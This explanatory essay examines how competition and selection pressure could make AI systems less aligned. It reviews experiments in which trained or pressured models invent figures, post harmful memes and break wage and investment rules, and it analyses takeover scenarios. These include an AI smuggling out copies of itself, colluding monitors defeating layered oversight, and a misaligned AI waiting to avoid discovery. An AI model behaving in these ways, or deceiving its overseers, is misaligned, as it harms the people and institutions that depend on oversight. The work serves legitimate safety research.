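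Competition may also make companies less careful about overseeing AI systems. Hendrycks describes a company whose staff check an AI system's work closely at first. After months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. A rival that keeps checking has higher costs. If the system later starts to behave badly, no one at the first company is looking for the problem.

### What pleasing users selects for

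Heylighen argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) that selection will make AI systems submissive. Living things must keep themselves going, so a thirsty animal searches for water, whereas an AI system does nothing to restore its electricity supply if the power fails. People select AI systems for satisfying users, so Heylighen expects the systems to flatter users rather than try to dominate them. He worries that chatbots will confirm people's unhealthy beliefs, and cites reports of users who developed psychosis or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them.

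Heylighen and Hendrycks could both be right about the same system. Suppose a man plans to spend his savings on a hopeless business. One chatbot calls the idea brilliant and another explains why it will fail. If he and enough other customers cancel their subscriptions to the critical chatbot, the flattering one spreads. Even if it doesn't want anything, it is submissive because it tells him what he wants to hear, and selfish in Hendrycks's sense because it spreads at his expense.

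Satisfaction is a proxy for being helped, and Goodhart's law applies to it. The proxy works well for tasks such as fixing a leaking tap, where the customer soon finds out whether the advice was good, but badly when the harm appears years later or falls on someone else. Heylighen's argument is therefore a reason to expect fewer power-seeking chatbots, but it doesn't show that selection will favour people's welfare. It also applies better to a chatbot that waits for questions than to an agent that works on its own for days.

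### How large must the penalty be?

Mohseni's bargaining model treats AI mostly as a single party, but Mohseni also considers a population of competing AI variants. Aligned variants give people a share x of their resources, while misaligned variants give nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. The penalty can be a fine, a loss of customers or a developer's decision to retire the system, so the population model includes domestication.

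Variants grow in proportion to what they keep. An aligned variant keeps 1 − x, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread if

σq < x

Misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty is smaller than the share of resources that aligned variants give up. Suppose aligned variants give people a tenth of their resources, and monitors catch 40 per cent of misaligned variants and take half of what they have. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so misaligned variants keep 0.8 of their resources on average, while aligned ones keep 0.9. If detection stays at 40 per cent, misaligned variants die out however many there are at the start.

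Detection might not stay there if AI systems monitor one another. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors catch nobody, so detection falls as they become more common:

| Misaligned share of the population | Detection | Expected penalty | Kept by misaligned variants | Kept by aligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
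| 75% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Misaligned variants die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above it. If detection is only 15 per cent even when almost every monitor is aligned, the expected penalty is at most 0.075, which is less than 0.1, so misaligned variants spread from any starting share. Removing all of a variant's resources would raise the penalty to 0.15, and misaligned variants would again die out if they started below a third of the population. The penalty has to be larger when aligned variants give people a larger share of their resources. If they gave 30 per cent, a penalty of 0.2 would no longer be enough to stop misaligned variants from spreading.

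In the dispute about breeding, Boudry thinks developers reliably retrain or replace systems that misbehave, which would make σq high. Müller and colleagues fear that q will fall as systems become more complex. Mohseni shares that concern and recommends monitors from outside the AI population.

He also simulated selection as AI became more capable and independent. At the start, 80 per cent of the AI population had an alignment of at least 0.99 and only 1 per cent had none. Without selection, people's welfare fell below its pre-AI level 75 per cent of the way along this path. With slow, medium and fast selection, this happened 68, 49 and 29 per cent of the way along. These figures depend on his assumptions, including that detection becomes less effective as AI becomes more capable.

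More basically, the model assumes that variants with more resources spread faster. Today's AI systems mostly own nothing, and companies decide how many copies to run based on what customers will pay for. The model fits better if the variants are automated firms that reinvest their profits, or agents that pay for their own computing. Giving something to people might also attract customers, and aligned variants could then grow faster without any penalties.

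### Evidence that could settle it

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for five properties: whether they can copy themselves on their own, whether changes to them persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and whether they have access to tools such as browsers and cloud computers. They also want developers to record each system's ancestry. A domesticated system could have most of these properties, so the clearest warning sign would be copies that nobody had chosen to make.

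To evolve in the wild, AI would have to escape and leave descendants that inherit useful changes. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* argued that the line between domesticated and feral AI had already collapsed, citing an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That would be a serious failure of control, but a single escape would not show that AI had begun to evolve. Better evidence would be several generations of escaped programs, each harder to remove than the last because of changes it had inherited.

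For systems that remain under human control, Boudry cites a claim that newer models do better on alignment tests, and calls this domestication at work. But scores would also rise if developers were selecting systems that merely look safe on those tests. Researchers could compare these scores with results from tests that developers had never used. Improvement on both would support Boudry's view, while improvement on only the familiar tests would support Hendrycks's.

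Sales and downloads would provide another test. Researchers could see whether customers leave a company when the public finds out that its AI agent cheats outsiders, or stay because the agent still makes them money. They could also see whether versions of public models with their safeguards removed gain users faster than the originals.

Auditors could estimate the chance of detection by planting 100 deliberately misaligned agents among a company's real ones. In Mohseni's example, where a variant caught by outside monitors loses half its resources, the monitors would have to catch more than 20 of the 100 to stop misaligned variants from spreading.

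## Does pressure to win make AI systems behave worse?

Selection changes which AI systems are common, but pressure to win can also change how a single system behaves. A developer might train a model on whatever attracts customers, which alters the model's internal numbers, so it keeps its new habits wherever people use it. A company might instead leave the model unchanged and write a prompt that sets a hard target or threatens the model with removal. Deleting the prompt removes that pressure. Researchers have tried both methods, mostly in simulations.

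### Training on what audiences choose

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for American congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The models based each text on a real product description, biography or article, and were instructed to stay faithful to it. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

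A third model, GPT-4o-mini, stood in for the public by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz. The model in training wrote two versions of each text, and the characters commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version most characters picked. In a second method, the model also learned to predict their comments. Each trained model then competed against the version from before this training, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content.

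All values below are percentages. A trained model that had learned nothing useful would win 50 per cent of its contests. "Invented figures" means any numbers that were not in the source, which El and Zou call disinformation.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, choices only | Qwen, with comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, choices only | Llama, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | – | 50.08 | 50.52 | – | 56.26 | 55.93 |
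| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: contests won | – | 52.41 | 53.04 | – | 54.16 | 54.87 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: invented figures | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: contests won | – | 55.44 | 57.51 | – | 52.82 | 52.43 |
| Social media: encouraging dangerous acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
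| Social media: invented figures | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

In 18 of the 20 comparisons, the trained model produced harmful texts more often than the original. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where posts with invented figures rose from 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In one example, a post said that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. A company that published a million posts a day with the trained model would put out about 31,000 more posts with invented figures each day than it would with the original.

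Other results are weaker than they appear. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. For Llama, training on choices alone raised the win rate by 6.26 points and misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, while adding the comments raised them by 5.93 points and 14.0 per cent. The abstract also pairs Llama's gain in votes with the rise in harm for Qwen, a different model.

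The 14.0 per cent rise is also only about three pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of those from the version trained with comments. The whole increase therefore comes from the first check, and it is smaller than the eight-pitch difference between the first and second checks of the untrained Llama's pitches.

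Winning and doing harm did not always go together, though the word "bargain" suggests they do. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from 9 to 15 when it learned from choices alone, but it won almost no extra sales. Llama won more contests on social media while inventing fewer figures.

### How far can simulated customers stand in for real ones?

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more contests, but harm rose in just 13 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language increased every time. Encouragement of dangerous acts fell in three of four comparisons. Invented figures on social media rose only for the Qwen model trained with comments.

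They also showed real people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with comments. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, which is close to its win rate with simulated customers. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but little evidence on whether deception was the reason. If 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches were misleading, only about one of the 49 in this test would have been, so most of the extra appeal must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

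The participants did not buy anything either. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real customer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, so training on sales after refunds might discourage such claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication. But a reader who sees a wrong death toll will probably never learn that it is wrong, so real feedback would correct some falsehoods much better than others.

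The experiment also involves less competition than the paper's title suggests. During training, the audience chose between two texts by the same model, so a monopolist could train its sales model this way and get the same result. The study is therefore mainly a test of Goodhart's law, with the audience's choice as the proxy. Competition matters because it gives firms a reason to use such training once a rival has done so. They would need little computing power, since each run took only one or two hours on a single high-end chip.

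AI companies can refuse to train their models for some uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks. A campaign could still train an open model on its own computer.

### What happens when agents face elimination?

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts but left the models unchanged. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as investors in a simulated social network. In each round, each model read about a real event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. It earned "karma", a score based on users' votes. Some memes were harmful, such as those that contained slurs, mocked a disability or made false claims about a public figure. The prompt warned that moderators might remove these.

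In the high-pressure version, the prompt raised the karma target and said that any agent missing it would leave the simulation. It also told the agent that it had been losing and was to blame. All ten models chose harmful memes more often, and the average share of harmful choices rose by 14.83 percentage points, from 43 to 58 per cent. GPT-5.1's share rose from 39 to 61 per cent, and Mistral Small's from 31 to 38 per cent.

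"Harmful" is a broad label. When the researchers reviewed 380 of the choices labelled harmful by hand, they judged 152 to be truly harmful and 228 merely edgy. The models also often chose such memes without any pressure, so the prompt increased an existing tendency.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Sakib and colleagues tested three of the models on 33 events and changed one element at a time. Telling agents to get as much karma as possible, using threatening language or setting a higher target did not increase harmful choices. Adding the elimination rule, even in calm wording, raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 1 to 17 percentage points, and another test on the same three models found an increase of 20 points. But the result fits the second step of the crowding-out argument, in which the threat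 of elimination makes competitors give things up.

It fits less well in another respect, because the harmful memes were a bad investment. Suppose a harmless meme and a harmful one each have a base score of 800. The harmless one earns 4,800 karma in the right community. The harmful one earns the same 70 per cent of the time, but moderators remove it the other 30 per cent, at a cost of 3,200. On average it earns

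0.7 × 4,800 − 0.3 × 3,200 = 2,400

In all 98 events, the best harmful meme had a lower expected value than the best harmless one. The agents did not know the exact payoffs and seem to have assumed that offensive content does well. When the ten models competed in a tournament, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that chose harmful memes about 90 per cent of the time finished last. Selecting agents by profit in this market would have favoured the better-behaved ones.

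Whether harmful memes are competitive depends on how strict the moderators are, which the researchers decide. In a typical event, harmful memes would become competitive if moderators removed fewer than about 9 per cent of them. The tournament therefore shows that rules can reward decent behaviour, but not that ordinary markets do.

Sakib and colleagues also conclude that removing posts does not deter the agents, which chose harmful memes 63 per cent of the time after losing a post and 35 per cent of the time otherwise. This comparison is misleading, because the agents that post the most harmful memes also tend to lose the most posts. Harmful choices did not fall when the researchers raised the removal rate from 30 to 50 per cent. This is a better test, and it supports their conclusion for the three models they tested.

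Fear of elimination seems a poor explanation for these results. Three models picked harmful memes 9.1 points more often when advising a client in the same situation than when investing for themselves. They may have treated the emergency as a reason to gamble, regardless of who was in trouble.

Pressure also changed what the agents wrote about their choices. Without pressure, GPT-5.1 mentioned some harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so only 43 per cent of the time. These figures come from a list of words such as "offensive" and "risk", which agreed only moderately with other models' judgements. However, a separate test supports the finding. Models that saw 92 of the memes outside the market called 81 of them harmful, but agents under pressure acknowledged harm in only 49. People who rely on an agent's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour could therefore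 miss more of it under pressure, when it is also more common.

### Targets that agents cannot meet within the rules

In *MemeEconomy*, an agent could reach its target by behaving well, but other experiments put a target and a rule in direct conflict. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 business decisions about investments, market prices, financial advice, wages and an online platform. The agents acted through software tools, so the researchers could check exactly what wage an agent had set or how many shares it had bought.

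In 258 of the cases, the agent had only a goal, such as cutting labour costs, and nobody asked it to break a rule. When the agents acted, they still broke a rule between 10.1 per cent (GLM-5) and 29.5 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B) of the time. One rule limited how much of a fund an agent could put into a single risky asset. GPT-5.4-mini exceeded this limit in 92 per cent of cases when it had a target for returns, but none of the eight models exceeded it when a user openly asked them to.

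This suggests that models trained to refuse bad requests may not recognise the same offence when it helps them reach a goal. But the pattern does not hold for every rule. Models broke minimum wage law at most 25 per cent of the time when they had only a cost target, and 44 to 100 per cent of the time when a user asked them to. Across all cases, six of the eight models committed more violations when asked.

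The phrase "without being asked" is also imprecise. In one of these cases, the company's draft plan already pays new staff 2,180 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320 given in the prompt. An agent that approved the plan would be going along with its employer's proposal. In the run that Ling and colleagues describe, Qwen2.5-7B raised the pay to 2,320.

The strongest evidence comes from the longer runs, in which agents made decisions for 30 periods and remembered what had happened before. The target became harder after every ten periods. In control runs that differed only in keeping the target the same, no agent broke the investment limit or paid less than the minimum wage.

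| | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment limit broken, average of eight models | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Minimum wage broken, average of eight models | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |

Only the target differed from the controls, so the target caused the violations. The agents broke the rules once they could no longer meet the target legally. In the last ten periods of the wage task, for example, the company wanted to pay 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum. Five models paid an illegal wage and three never did. GPT-5.4 was one of the three, but it broke the investment limit in every decision after the target rose, so obeying one law did not mean a model would obey another. In a third setting, with a legal ceiling on prices, raising the target did not change the behaviour of seven of the eight models.

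Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested whether AI agents admit that a target is impossible, as an honest employee would. In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight. After several searches, it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and it booked a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the urgent wording, the agent apologised and explained that no permitted route would arrive in time.

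The researchers tested five models on travel planning, web tasks, software tools and a medical scenario. A justified refusal counted as success when a task was impossible.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
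| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

Jiang and Tang interpret this as agents sacrificing safety to complete the task. That describes GPT-4o well and Llama slightly. The other three followed fewer rules and also succeeded less often, which looks more like difficulty with a harder task than a strategy of giving up safety for success.

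They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because GPT-4o produced the most elaborate excuses. But GPT-4o also scored the excuses, and it still followed more rules under pressure than any other model. Hiding the urgency and the failed searches from the part of the agent that made the plan cut Gemini's loss of compliance from 22.4 points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6.

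### Do the models understand the game?

An agent that makes a risky choice in a simulation may be giving in to pressure, or it may have misread the situation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) examines this with a simple model of an AI development race. In each round, two companies choose between safe work, which moves them forward by 1 step, and unsafe work, which moves them forward by 1.5 steps and earns more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and ends at a random time. The leader wins a prize of 100 but may then lose everything it has earned in a disaster. The chance of disaster grows with the share of the leader's work that was unsafe.

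Suppose the race lasts nine rounds. If both companies always work safely, they split the prize and each earns 59. If one always works unsafely and the other safely, the unsafe one wins and earns 121.6, unless there is a disaster. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the unsafe company earns about 109 on average, more than it would by working safely. With a 90 per cent chance, it earns only about 12. An agent has to keep track of the race and weigh these risks to choose well.

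The researchers put 685 questions about the game to Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time, updated it correctly 22 per cent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed with the presentation. When the letter P stood for safe work and Q for unsafe, changing the story around the game changed the model's play in six cases. With the letters swapped, changing the story had no effect. A player who understood the game should play the same way whichever letter means "safe", though a weakness in how the researchers assigned the letters makes this comparison less certain.

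This is a reason not to infer greed or recklessness from an agent's moves. It doesn't overturn the other findings, because the audit covered one small, older model, and GPT-5.1 may understand its tasks much better. Some harms also don't depend on what a model understands. An illegally low wage is just as low if the agent misread the law, and an invented death toll misleads readers whatever the cause.

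Pham and colleagues also had seven newer models play the race and compared them with people. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe work 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The models behaved very differently under the same competition. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five.

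Instructions mattered far more. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 points, depending on the model. The wording of instructions also affected how language models set prices. In both cases, a firm's owners could probably make its agents much more careful by changing the instructions. But they might not want to in a real race, where much of the damage could fall on other people, whereas the game puts only the company's own winnings at risk.

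### Would stronger models resist the pressure?

More capable models often behave better to begin with. In Ling and colleagues' tests of single decisions, GPT-5.4 broke rules 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. But pressure can still make more capable models behave worse. In *MemeEconomy*, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 had the largest increases in harmful choices, although two small Gemma models chose harmful memes much more often overall. GPT-5.4 exceeded the investment limit in only 2 per cent of single decisions with a return target, but did so every time once a rising target had become impossible to meet. A low rate of rule-breaking in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when it can't succeed without breaking the rules.

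These results can't be extended to models trained on audience feedback. El and Zou trained only small models, and rewarded them for popularity but not accuracy. A developer could check facts during training and penalise falsehoods, as El and Zou suggest. A stronger model might find honest ways to persuade that a small one misses, which would reduce the harm. It might also learn which falsehoods the checker overlooks. These five studies don't show which effect would be larger.

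The five also did not let successful agents expand at the expense of others over a long period, which is what the crowding-out argument is about. In a better test, several online shops would train their sales models on real purchases for some months, and half of the shops would also penalise false claims. If the shops using the penalty kept their customers, accuracy would have done their business little harm. If they steadily lost business to the others, they would have a reason to drop the penalty, and customers would have to rely on refunds, reviews and the law.

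## How does this differ from AI systems seizing control?

An AI agent that pays illegal wages to meet a target is still working for its employer, whereas many of the best-known warnings about AI concern systems that would turn against everyone. Researchers call this risk "loss of control", a term that also covers some slower ways for people to lose influence.

### What counts as loss of control?

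The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, says that in such scenarios AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and bases its emergency planning on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". If the software that runs a country's electricity grid stops obeying its operators, and engineers can replace it only by leaving the country without power for a month, regaining control is extremely costly. If the software has copied itself to machines that nobody can find, regaining control may be impossible. Losing control permanently needn't mean extinction, since people might survive indefinitely with no influence over what happens.

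Some people use the term more loosely. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others apply only to very advanced AI.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, for example by disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to systems that are too complex, opaque or fast for anyone to supervise properly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says they may do so because they trust the systems or because competitors already have. Passive loss of control only requires people to stop checking the systems, so it can happen without an AI system that can evade people and tends to do so.

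Passive loss of control overlaps with gradual disempowerment but is not the same. If AI did nearly all the work and thirty people directed it, everyone else could lose their influence even though those thirty still controlled the systems. A rogue program could also escape permanently while people still ran the economy.

### Two takeover stories

In a takeover, AI systems deliberately seize power against human resistance. The computer scientist Boaz Barak summarises two versions in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). One comes from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which an AI called Sable begins to want to escape. It manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire and smuggles out copies of itself. It then releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and laboratories. It uses these to make itself more intelligent, then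 pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology that leave the Earth uninhabitable.

*AI 2027* describes a more gradual takeover. An AI company uses each generation of AI to build and align the next. Each new generation is more capable but may be less trustworthy. Eventually, a badly misaligned system called Agent 4 secretly ensures that its successor is even more misaligned.

Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability, but he still thinks it's unlikely. Current models cheat, lie and ignore instructions, but their failures are usually related to the task. A model might pass a test by exploiting a loophole, but it doesn't generally pretend to work while pursuing an unrelated plan.

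Developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Suppose each monitor misses 40 per cent of bad actions. If three monitors fail independently, only 6.4 per cent of bad actions would get past all of them. But if the monitors share a secret goal with the system they are watching, adding more of them does not help.

Barak acknowledges that scheming could emerge in more capable models and that it will become harder to test for. He also doubts that misalignment will stay constant as AI helps to build its successors. If misalignment grew by 10 per cent with each generation, it would be almost seven times as great after 20 generations, whereas if it shrank by 10 per cent each time, about an eighth would remain. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says that this is not yet certain.

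### Christiano's whimper and bang

The 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow failure, a "whimper", and a sudden one, a "bang". Christiano argued that failure would probably not look like a sudden attack by a malicious machine.

In the "whimper" scenario, the trouble starts because machine learning is best at goals people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep those that work. Trial and error helps Bob much less in working out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. As AI improves, institutions get better at hitting their measurable targets, and goals that are hard to measure fall further behind. In this scenario, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors own ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them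 into thinking that their money is changing the world.

For a while, people notice such problems and choose better proxies. But the job eventually becomes too complicated for them, so they give it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people get richer during this period, so people may never all agree that things have gone wrong. In effect, Christiano applies Goodhart's law to a whole society, and the result is passive loss of control.

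In the bang scenario, AI systems seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well in training, because performing well would help it gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how common these systems would be, but he worries that many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence. But training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were sophisticated enough to fake it.

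If influence-seeking systems did become widespread, they would behave well as long as it benefited them. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might cause some automated systems to fail, and the disruption would spread to others. Once people could no longer recover from such a breakdown, influence-seeking systems would gain more from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. This might not even involve violence. Generals could give an order and find that the automated army did not carry it out, and that their attempts to respond failed in the same way.

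AI systems seizing control would be an active takeover, whereas unchecked optimisation would crowd out human interests gradually. A takeover could happen without one brilliant AI with a secret plan, but it does require a society that already depends on AI, which the gradual process would create.

### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. The best known is the "production web":

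1. Companies adopt AI management assistants, which their developers have tuned to make businesses productive.
2. Companies that automate more of their management negotiate faster and make more deals, so their rivals follow.
3. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Together with new manufacturers that can build almost anything, they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
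4. The firms' own board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content.
5. People realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival. By then they rely on the firms for basic needs, and the factories are too widespread and well defended to shut down.
6. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't.

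A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that would continue even if different people or machines took part. Here, that process is the competitive pressure to produce. The outcome resembles Alexander's ascended economy, but it results from competition rather than from an accumulation of small errors.

Christiano objected that the firms in this story must be misaligned with their owners. Shareholders want to breathe, so an AI chief executive that served them well would warn them about the oxygen and work hard to protect it. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the board tells its AI to stop checking decisions with board members because the meetings slow the company down. The AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement.

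They also disagreed about how many resources it would take to look after people. Christiano thought it would take so few that firms or states could keep doing it and still compete. Critch accepted that the amount would be tiny in the long run, but thought that those who ignored human values could gain a large advantage early on.

In his reply, Critch explains well how a company could drift away from what its owners want, but gives a weaker explanation of why thousands of fairly well-aligned systems would fail to prevent a shortage that was killing their owners. The production web is therefore a more convincing account of how people lose influence than of how they die out.

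### Sudden events and slow accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe "decisive" if a sudden event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and "accumulative" if smaller harms build up until they cross a critical threshold. She is responding to philosophers such as Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment.

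Suppose fake news weakens trust in elections, automation weakens trade unions and constant cyberattacks weaken the banks. A country might cope with each of these alone but collapse if all three are followed by a financial crisis. The crisis would look like the cause, although it might have done little damage ten years earlier. Christiano's bang also follows a long build-up, so a fast collapse doesn't show that the danger arose suddenly. Barak guesses that if AGI's arrival went badly, the most likely reason would be a "hot mess" of many problems with no single cause.

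### Takeover, disempowerment and traps compared

Takeover and gradual disempowerment are outcomes, while a multipolar trap is a kind of competition that can lead to either.

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Multipolar trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must any AI want power? | Yes | No | No, and it needs no AI at all |
| Is it enough to align each AI system with its owner? | Mostly, unless an owner wants to seize power | Disputed | No, since each system would help its owner compete |
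| How fast do events move? | Perhaps days or weeks at the end, after a longer preparation | Years or decades | As fast as competitors can copy one another |
| What are the warning signs? | AI systems that deceive developers, evade monitors or copy themselves, though a careful one might show no signs | A falling share of income from work, and officials who approve whatever AI recommends | Competitors who say they would stop if the others did |
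| Could people reverse course? | Probably not once it succeeds | Yes at first, but at a rising cost | Yes, with an enforceable agreement, unless the damage is permanent |

The entry "disputed" means that Kulveit and his critics disagree about whether owners would keep control of AI systems that served them faithfully.

### How one scenario can lead to another

Competition can push companies to release systems they don't trust. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe races in which developers deploy AI before they have tested it adequately. Suppose five companies each have a model with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if released. If all five release their models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent. If one company holds back, the chance falls only to 7.8 per cent, and that company loses its customers to the other four.

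Companies do sometimes hold back. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, describes reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, doubt whether some of their internal models could be released safely at all. Because these doubts arise before release, they show that the pressure can be resisted, but not for how long.

Dependence on AI would also make a takeover easier. Apollo Research warns that society could drift into a "state of vulnerability", in which a loss of control becomes much more dangerous. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers, or about twelve for every person alive. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from undoing the change. AI systems would already be running power stations and armies,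 so a rogue AI would not have to win over or defeat the people who run them in a less automated world.

*What failure looks like* points out that societies often act only after a clear warning. If developers fix every minor failure promptly, there may be no medium-sized accident to prompt people to reduce their dependence on AI before a disaster.

Measures against one danger can also increase another. Limiting the most powerful models to a few trusted organisations makes it harder for criminals to misuse them, but it gives those organisations more power over everyone else. Barak is particularly worried about this. He prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, and wants courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens to have their own strong AI to monitor governments. But wide access is also risky, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its files are public.

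### Which would happen first?

Anyone who finds the Sable story plausible can object that slow displacement would never finish. Replacing people throughout the economy and government could take decades, while a misaligned AI might be able to seize power within a few years. Christiano accepts part of this, saying that if AI improved fast enough, he would expect something closer to the traditional takeover story, with the same problems occurring inside one AI company instead of across the world.

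But an AI that could act early may do better to wait. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of seizing power now, and society's growing dependence on AI raises that chance by 3 percentage points each year. If developers have a 10 per cent chance of discovering and replacing it within the year, waiting a year reduces its overall chance to 0.9 × 43, or 38.7 per cent, so it does better to act now. If the chance of discovery is only 2 per cent, waiting raises its overall chance to 42.1 per cent. A misaligned AI could therefore behave well throughout a long period of displacement, especially if nobody was looking hard for signs of misalignment. Rival AI systems might give it a reason to act sooner, since one of them could seize power first.

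Slow displacement can happen without a misaligned AI of this kind. In the account by 80,000 Hours, the systems follow human directions throughout. When a company's board tries to overrule its AI, the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar worry in July 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that people might come to rely on AI they couldn't understand, and that society could "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone meaning harm.

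80,000 Hours acknowledges that people who avoid the other dangers of AI might be able to ask advanced AI for help with this one, provided they ask while they can still act on the advice.

The contrast with takeover can also make the slow scenarios sound gentler than they are, since displacement might be peaceful only because nobody could effectively resist it. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, has complained that such stories leave readers thinking no robot armies are involved. He argues that by that stage every effective army would be robotic, so people who resisted would face a force they couldn't defeat.

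### When people choose to hand over decisions

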